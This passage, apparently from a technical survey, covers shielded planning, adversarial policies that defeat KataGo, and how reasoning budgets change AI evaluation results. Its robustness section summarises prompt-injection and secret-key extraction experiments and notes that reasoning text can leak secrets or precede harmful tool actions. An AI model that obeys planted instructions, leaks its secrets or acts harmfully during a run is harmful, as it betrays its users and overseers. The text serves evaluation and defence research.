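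| Task | Reward range | Average return, plain | Average return, shielded | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 110 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Tiger | 60 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 121 |
| Tiger | 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
| Robot | 103 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| Robot | 90 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 12 |
| Robot | 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| Robot | 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |

In Tiger, the shield restored the full return even when the solver had fitted its rules to faulty runs. The expert's template covers every action in this problem, and the 90% confidence requirement keeps the worst decisions out of the rules. The robot's shield limits only top speed, so it can't correct a planner that moves too slowly along a clear path. The robot shield's gain in the last row was not statistically significant.

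A rule fitted to past runs doesn't prove that the planner is safe. The solver fits the rule to what the planner did, so if most recorded runs contain the same mistake and the expert's requirements don't exclude it, the rule will contain it too. The shield does guarantee that the agent takes a restricted action only when its belief satisfies the rule or comes close to it. But the belief may be wrong, and the tolerance may be too loose. The tolerance that Mazzi and colleagues chose would let a belief of about 90% pass a threshold of 96.6%, and at 90% opening a door loses money on average. This didn't matter in Tiger, where beliefs jump from 85% to 97%, but it could matter in a problem with beliefs in between.

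### Copying the search into a faster network

In the Pac-Man experiments, plain MCTS took 200 seconds on average to choose a move. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) trained neural networks to imitate slow but well-informed decision procedures. Such a network can play on its own or supply quick advice to a search.

The first test used Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes. The game is small enough for a model checker, a program that analyses every state, to compute the best policy exactly. That policy reached the target in 93% of games, and a network trained on it did so in 81%. MCTS reached the target in 77% of games, and a network trained on MCTS did so in 69%. Both networks did worse than the method they imitated, but the one trained on the best policy still did better than MCTS.

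For Pac-Man, Chakraborty and colleagues used a model checker to calculate which moves gave the best chance of surviving the next eight steps, and trained a network to predict these chances. Training on random positions worked badly because they seldom include the critical ones. The researchers therefore let the network play, found the positions where its predictions were wrong by more than 0.2, added the correct answers to the training data and trained it again. After five rounds, the network survived for 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% for the model checker's policy and 18% for a network trained on the same number of random positions. Building the data set and training took about 9,000 hours of processor time.

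The usual measure of a copy, how often it agrees with the original, can be misleading. A network that is right in every state but one may still walk into a hole every time it reaches that state. Chakraborty and colleagues instead play many simulated games and measure the average reward. To estimate it to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, the number of independent games they need is

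n ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, 738 games are enough to be within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The model checker's calculations apply to the original advice, so a claim about how safely the network plays has to rest on games like these, and it holds only for the simulator that produced them.

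## Does more search protect a strong agent from serious mistakes?

More search makes a game-playing program much stronger on average, but it did not stop KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, from losing to an opponent that a human novice can beat. Researchers showed this in experiments published between 2022 and 2024, allowing KataGo up to ten million visits per move.

### How much strength search adds

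Researchers usually measure playing strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its predicted chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives a chance of about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, the same network played much better as its search tree grew from one position towards 512. A network trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating.

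Search also makes Go agents much stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that a leading KataGo network of 2022 was rated about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. Its rating rose to about 3,063 with 8 visits per move and about 4,500 with 512. The best human player was rated 3,845, so KataGo with 512 visits should win about 98% of games against that player.

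### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues then trained an *adversary*, a program meant only to beat this network. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run the network on any position, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version or a larger search budget each time the adversary won often enough.

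The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary with a different trap. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary led KataGo to build a group that closed into a ring, slowly surrounded the ring, and captured it. The adversary used 600 visits per move in these games:

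| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing rule | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| 4,096, without the rule | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million, without the rule | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million, without the rule | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

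The adversary clearly won less often at a million visits than at 4,096. The intervals for one million and ten million visits overlap so much that these games can't show whether the last tenfold increase helped. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

### Why the search misses the trap

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

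Tree search relies on the network to evaluate the positions at the edge of the tree. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, every line of play that stops before the capture returns a high value, and averaging thousands of these values doesn't correct the error. Only lines that reach the capture can correct it, and nothing in particular steers the search that far. More visits don't shrink the part of Shah, Xie and Xu's error bound that comes from the network's evaluation errors.

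David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone around a ring-shaped group without detecting when it has gone full circle. It would then count the same empty points several times and overrate the group's safety. Wang and colleagues found that the rings themselves cause errors in the network's evaluations. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone to break the ring. This barely affected who was winning, but it greatly changed the evaluations of many KataGo versions. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so a program that learns by playing itself seldom encounters one.

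To see how much search would fix the mistake, the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten positions with 50,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000.

These games came from an early version of the adversary. The final version had practised against more search and set deeper traps. On average, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came 8.4 moves before it happened, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. If a search has to consider five moves at each turn, two extra moves multiply the number of lines of play by 25. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

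Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which play better than any human. A Go expert on the team learned the trap from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. So an engineer who used one of these programs to check another's moves couldn't count on it to notice the trap.

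### Defences and retrained opponents

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network when it used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%, with an interval of 7–33%) at 100,000.

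Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

- **More practice positions.** They attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on ring positions for much longer.
- **Repeated rounds.** They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the result, and did this nine times.
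- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

All three defended programs lost many games to new adversaries:

| Defended program | Trap | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
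| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
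| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" trap, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

Training against known attacks made them much less effective. After Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%. But the May network still lost to the larger ring. Including its earlier training, the adversary that found this trap used about 9% as much computation as KataGo.

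In the repeated rounds, every adversary used some form of ring. A person who could defend against one form could almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo's training against one form didn't reliably protect it against the next. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. *Position* describes a similar sequence elsewhere in machine learning.

*Position* (2025) describes how defenders responded to single-step attacks by training on them, and attackers then developed multi-step versions.

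The vision transformer's losses show that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that reasons exactly as it does. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer networks and reduced the attack's success from 70% to 24% on 24 games from the original adversary. This is an improvement against the old attack, but KataGo's resistance to that attack did not protect it from retrained adversaries.

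These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, when its developer began releasing a larger network that Tseng and colleagues did not test.

### How much the extra search helped

More search reduced KataGo's losses, especially against some attacks. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The gift trap also stops working at large budgets, because it always takes effect within a few moves, where a deeper search finds it. With a ring, however, the adversary can make the decisive move almost any number of moves before the capture.

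Against the original ring adversary, search helped much less than it does in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimate that fifty times as many visits add about 834 points to an older KataGo network's rating. A gain of that size would have cut the adversary's win rate from 97% to about 23%. Even when KataGo used 2,400 times as many visits, the adversary still won 72% of games. Tseng and colleagues similarly found that defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves with a fixed search budget.

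Some of the fall in the adversary's win rate also came from its own mistakes. It predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and these predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. In five of the nine games it lost at a million visits, it reached a winning position and then made an error. When the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. A better adversary would probably have won more often than the table shows.

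Nobody designed the 2022 KataGo network to be secure, and few agents face an opponent who can run a private copy and train against it for months. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. If nobody stands to gain from an agent's failures, the adversary's win rates are a poor estimate of how often the agent will fail.

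However, the objection doesn't explain the later results, because Wu and Tseng's team trained their programs specifically against these traps. The defences did make attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make them impractical.

### What a playing record can certify

KataGo's rating correctly predicts that it will beat professionals. It also predicts that KataGo will beat anyone who loses to amateurs, but KataGo loses to the adversary, which amateurs can beat. As Jones points out, Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A certificate based on a rating therefore has to state which opponents the rating covers.

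Such a weakness can also grow while an agent's rating rises. Tseng and colleagues tested their vision transformer and a small convolutional network at several stages of training. As both networks became stronger, they also became more vulnerable to the original adversary, which a developer who tracked only the ratings would have missed.

Testing against a known attack gives a similarly narrow result. KataGo played 400 games against the original adversary without a loss, which by the rule of three supports a loss rate below 0.75% against that adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network.

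For opponents who adapt, a developer could instead report how much effort an attacker put in and how little it achieved. For example, after the nine rounds of training, an adversary that had used about 1,400 days of computation on one graphics processor won 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But 4% would not have been a safe limit for a more determined attacker, because the adversary from the last round, which had used about 7,300 days, won 59% against the same program at the same number of visits.

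## Do a reasoning model's test results hold when it is given more time to think?

A reasoning model's test results often change when it is given more time to think. A model that fails a hard problem within one million tokens may solve it within ten million, so a test at the smaller budget can understate what the model can do. Results on safe behaviour can also change. In some experiments longer reasoning made models much better at ignoring malicious instructions, while in others it made no difference or gave the models more chances to write something harmful.

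*Inference compute* is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that developers have recently improved their models by letting them use more inference compute. The gains were particularly large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

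### One long attempt or many short ones

A developer can let a model use ten million tokens in a single attempt. This is *serial* use of inference compute, and it lets the model build on its earlier work and correct its mistakes. The developer can instead split the same tokens across ten separate attempts of one million each, which is *parallel* use.

The parallel case follows a simple formula. If a result occurs with probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in k attempts is

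1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 2%, this gives 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred.

Whether a rare correct answer helps depends on how the scaffold picks the final answer. If the scaffold can run tests that identify a correct program, a model that solves a task in 2% of attempts will solve it 87% of the time when given a hundred attempts. If the scaffold instead picks the most common answer, it will usually not pick one that appears in only 2% of attempts.

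A harmful action, such as deleting a customer's files, does its damage even if the scaffold picks a different attempt. An agent that takes a harmful action in only 0.1% of its attempts would do so at least once on 9.5% of tasks if it made 100 attempts at each.

These figures hold only if the model is equally likely to fail on every task. Suppose instead that it fails every time on 2% of tasks and never on the others. Its average failure rate is still 2%, but a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen task would have only a 2% chance of including any failures. Testers can tell the two cases apart by running each task several times.

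There is no such formula for serial use, because each step depends on the steps before it. Researchers have to measure the effect.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Their main experiment used three generations of models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All six models worked on five benchmarks:

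- **Terminal-Bench 2.0:** 86 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- **SWE-Bench Pro:** 100 changes to real software projects.
- **FrontierMath:** 12 expert-level mathematics problems.
- **Humanity's Last Exam:** 100 specialist questions from many fields.
- **HealthBench (Hard):** 100 medical conversations, which a language model marks against criteria written by doctors.

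McFadyen and colleagues added results from two of the institute's earlier cybersecurity tests. Ten models had tried 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Five models had tried The Last Ones, a long simulated attack with 32 milestones. In total, the study covers seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

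Each run in the main experiment had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The limits for the cybersecurity tests were 50 and 100 million. When a run grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part of the run with the model's own summary, a step called *compaction*. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second language model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

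The researchers ran every task ten times with each model, five times under each of two conditions. With *no feedback*, the scaffold told the model only that it had saved the answer. With *oracle feedback*, it told the model whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. For HealthBench, it reported a partial score. The cybersecurity tests used only oracle feedback.

To show how results depend on the budget, McFadyen and colleagues drew a scaling curve for each model and benchmark. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if any submitted answer is correct and 0 otherwise, or the best score in the case of HealthBench. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's credit at a budget of t tokens is

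Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the scaling curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. For example, suppose that one of four runs succeeds after 200,000 tokens, another after 3 million, and the other two never do. The curve is then 0 up to 200,000 tokens, 25% from there to 3 million, and 50% beyond.

A curve of this kind can never fall, because a model that finds the right answer keeps its credit even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. For runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also scored only the first or only the last answer, and solve rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then moved away from them. The curves therefore show what a model can reach with a given budget, but a user who takes the last answer may get something worse.

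### How much the larger budgets added

The table compares the six models' average score at the top of the usual range of published budgets with their average score at the study's limit. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget between those two points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
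| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Testing these models on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam with the usual amount of thinking would have missed a substantial part of what they could do. The gains from more thinking varied widely between models, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means between one and two more problems solved.

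The gain on Terminal-Bench was small, but the token budget rose by only 37%. Relative to that increase, scores rose faster than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, however, the extra tokens in a single run added very little.

Cybersecurity scores also kept rising. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag exercises, as were three of the five models at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated attack. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off early in the attack, probably because the later steps were too hard for it. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the milestones.

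Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks and solved them in more of their runs, but they didn't consistently need fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A test at a small budget can therefore understate the newest model's ability the most, and a developer who uses one to compare two generations may miss much of the progress between them.

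### Why a curve levels off

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level if it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the limit. They estimate this rate from the last doubling of the budget:

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as level if it gained less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

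A level curve may mean that the model can't do any better, but it may also result from the test's rules. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% on FrontierMath ended because the model kept repeating its answer. The rest reached the token limit. Since few models were still working near the limit, the end of the curve is weak evidence of what they would have achieved if they had continued. The limit stopped runs more often on Terminal-Bench, where about a third of those without feedback used all their tokens.

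Feedback can also change a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers raised its score by 9.3 points without feedback on its earlier ones and by 25.2 points when it was told whether they were right. A deployed agent may get such feedback if it writes software and can run tests, but rarely when it answers an expert's open question.

McFadyen and colleagues then divided the same total budget among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. For HealthBench, they counted a score above the median of 0.38 as a success.

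| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

HealthBench had the flattest serial curve but gained the most from parallel runs. Some of that gain would be lost in practice, because someone would have to identify the best of the ten answers. But a tester who saw only the serial curve could wrongly conclude that extra computation was useless on these tasks.

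Parallel runs helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, so splitting a budget across several runs can also understate what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit on what more elaborate scaffolds could achieve.

### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent must work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it takes. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs it with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. With the *Standard* harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

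ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026, a score from the adapted setup. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six settings of reasoning effort:

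| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly changed the score. The model mostly needed to keep the reasoning it had already done, though a tester who had only the Standard results might conclude that it needed to think more. On games that both setups solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

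The table also shows that reasoning effort is a poor measure of total computation. Maximum effort cost about half as much as no reasoning under the Standard harness, perhaps because a model that plans its moves well needs fewer of them. Going from no reasoning to a little halved the score, so anyone who had tested only those two settings would have expected more reasoning to lower the score.

OpenAI had found a similar effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the gain from keeping earlier reasoning and turning on compaction. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

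The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role in the GPT-6 result. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, and even three times that score would be far below GPT-6 Astra's. The high score needed both a better model and a harness that let the model use its own work.

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code. The model built its own tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to predict the patrols, and a third to compare the predictions with what happened. An auditor examining the agent before release could not have read these programs, because the model wrote them during the game.

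### Does more reasoning help a model to resist attacks?

The results so far concern what a model can do. The safety worry is that an attacker may get the model to break its rules, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Longer reasoning might help the model notice the trick, or it might give the attack more chances to work.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much the model reasoned and how much effort the attacker put in, and measured the fraction of answers in which the attacker succeeded. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

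Some of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the researchers had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". On tasks like these, attacks generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

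In some settings, though, a little more reasoning at first made attacks more successful, apparently because the model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Requests for harmful information also remained a problem, because attackers could often find a wording for which an answer didn't clearly break the rules. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it doesn't settle what a vague rule means, and human judges disagreed about these cases too.

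An attack success rate near zero applies only to the attacks that Zaremba and colleagues tried, not to any developed later. KataGo's clean record against the original adversary was limited in the same way.

### Whether the reasoning stays hidden

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-source reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets between 100 and 16,000 tokens. The software made a model give its final answer when it reached the limit and prompted it to continue when it was about to stop early.

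They used three tests. In the first, a document contained an unrelated instruction that the model was supposed to ignore. In the second, a user tried to extract a secret key from the model's own instructions. The third consisted of harmful requests that the model should refuse. Wu and colleagues scored the final answers, and separately scored the text of the reasoning. The percentages in the table are the share of cases in which the model behaved safely:

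| Test | Final answer, from 100 to 16,000 tokens | Reasoning text, from 100 to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore an inserted instruction | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Keep a key secret | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Refuse harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed at about 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

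The final answers agree with Zaremba and colleagues' results. More reasoning helped when the prompt stated a clear rule, such as not to follow instructions in the document, and made little difference when the request was harmful.

The reasoning text became less safe for a simple reason. If each token carries a risk of at least p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is at least

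1 − (1 − p)^L

This is the formula for parallel attempts, with tokens in place of attempts. If the risk is one in 100,000 per token, the total risk is about 0.1% over 100 tokens and 15% over 16,000. The total risk can't fall as the text gets longer, because later tokens don't erase earlier ones. But the real risk per token varies, so the experiment was needed to find out how large the effect is. For example, a model that has recognised an inserted instruction and decided to ignore it may be at very little risk from then on.

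The same run can count as safe when only the answer is checked and unsafe when the reasoning is checked too. For example, a model may work through an inserted instruction in its reasoning and then leave it out of its answer. This does no harm if the user receives only a summary of the document. But a secret key has leaked as soon as it appears in reasoning that the attacker can read, even if the answer omits it.

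Many companies hide their models' reasoning, but this doesn't solve the problem for an agent that calls tools while it reasons. If the agent sends an email halfway through, a sensible final answer won't undo that. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this danger in a small experiment, and they also note that attackers can sometimes reconstruct hidden reasoning. A safety test for such an agent has to count every action it takes during the run. Whether the written reasoning shows why the model acted is a separate question.

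### When the model misreads its input

Longer reasoning helped much less against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues used pictures that other researchers had changed slightly to fool image-recognition models. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that the success rate of these attacks against a version of o1 that can process images fell only from 46% to 39% at the largest amount of reasoning shown.

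McDonald and colleagues propose that inference compute helps a model resist attacks more when the components of the attacked input resemble its training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). A model can't apply a rule to an altered image it can't make sense of, however long it reasons. They therefore expect models that already resist attacks to gain most from extra computation.

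The researchers tested this on three related image models, which had average scores of 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 on attacked images. They told each model to ignore any text in a picture, then attacked the picture to make the model repeat a set sentence. They measured the attacker's *loss*, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the sentence. After 300 steps, the most resistant model's loss was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it, while the middle model's was 7.2 with it and 7.0 without. The weakest model produced the sentence despite the instruction.

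That experiment supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because adding an instruction is different from reasoning for longer. A test on InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model, is more direct. Longer reasoning gave the model little protection until the researchers retrained its image-processing part to withstand altered images, after which reasoning helped significantly. One test image showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave a wrong answer.

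As with KataGo and the rings of stones, the extra computation relied on a misreading of the situation. The evidence for RICH comes mainly from attacks on images, so it is less certain how well the hypothesis predicts the effect of malicious text on an agent.

### When longer reasoning does not improve judgement

*Inverse scaling* means that performance gets worse with more computation. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer runs can harm performance. McFadyen and colleagues' own cumulative curves could not have shown such a decline, but the last answers on HealthBench did show one.

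*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning makes models less prone to the biases psychologists have found in human decisions. It used 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter. For example, one version might mention an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate. People tend to move their estimates towards such a number, a bias called anchoring.

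Kraishan measured bias as the shift in the average answer, divided by the length of the scale. If the average moved from 4 to 6 on an 11-point scale, the bias was 2/10 = 0.2. In 12,350 calls to seven models, more reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any model. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Telling models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but five is too few to rule out chance.

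The experiment also showed that a model may not use the extra time it gets. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded the average number used:

| Model | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned for the same length at all three limits because the service converted them into a single level of effort. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. A report that gave only the limits would wrongly imply an eightfold increase in thinking. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning for tens of thousands of tokens. All these models are also older than the current leaders.

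Reviews suggest that current models can be highly capable and still have poor judgement. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, as able to solve extremely hard problems while often misjudging what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's assessment, based partly on other users' comments, and it doesn't compare different amounts of reasoning. But it is a reason not to treat a high capability score as evidence of good behaviour.

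### What a test report has to state

A reader can't interpret a score without knowing how the model was able to use its computation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, and comparing models at the same budgets under the same rules. For a certificate, the report should give at least:

- **The budget:** the token limit, the effort setting, the tokens the model actually used, and the share of runs that reached the limit.
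- **The attempts:** how many the agent makes at each task, and how the scaffold picks among them.
- **The scaffold:** its version and tools, what it keeps or summarises from earlier steps, what feedback it gives, and what ends a run.
- **The scoring:** whether one correct answer is enough or only the last one counts, and whether a safety test covers the reasoning and intermediate actions as well as the final answer.

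For example, a developer might state that an agent solved 67 of 100 software tasks in one run each, with a limit of 30 million tokens and the project's own tests as feedback. If a customer runs the same model without those tests, the figure no longer applies.

None of these experiments shows how a model will perform beyond the reasoning budgets tested. If its capability is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound on what it can do. Even after capability levels off, feedback, parallel runs or a different scaffold may raise it further. It is also uncertain whether more reasoning makes behaviour safer, because the success rate of attacks can rise before it falls, and final answers can become safer while the reasoning becomes less safe.

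A developer can avoid having to extrapolate by making the scaffold enforce the same limits on tokens and attempts that were used in the test. This protection is weak for a model that anyone can download, because users can replace the scaffold and remove the limits.

An upper limit also doesn't ensure that the model thinks for as long as it did in the test. Zaremba and colleagues tried attacks intended to make a model think less, and Kraishan's models often stopped far below their limits. If a safety claim depends on long reasoning, the developer has to test the model with short reasoning too, or have the scaffold block any action that follows too little reasoning.

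## Can each decision be checked just before it is carried out?

Engineers can leave a planner unverified if they put a smaller, verified system between it and the world. That system checks each proposed action and substitutes a safe one if the check fails. The safety guarantee holds however the planner reaches its decisions, so the planner can be a tree search, a neural network or a person. The guarantee requires an accurate model of what each action will do, and a safe alternative for every action that fails the check.

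### Answers that are easier to check than to find

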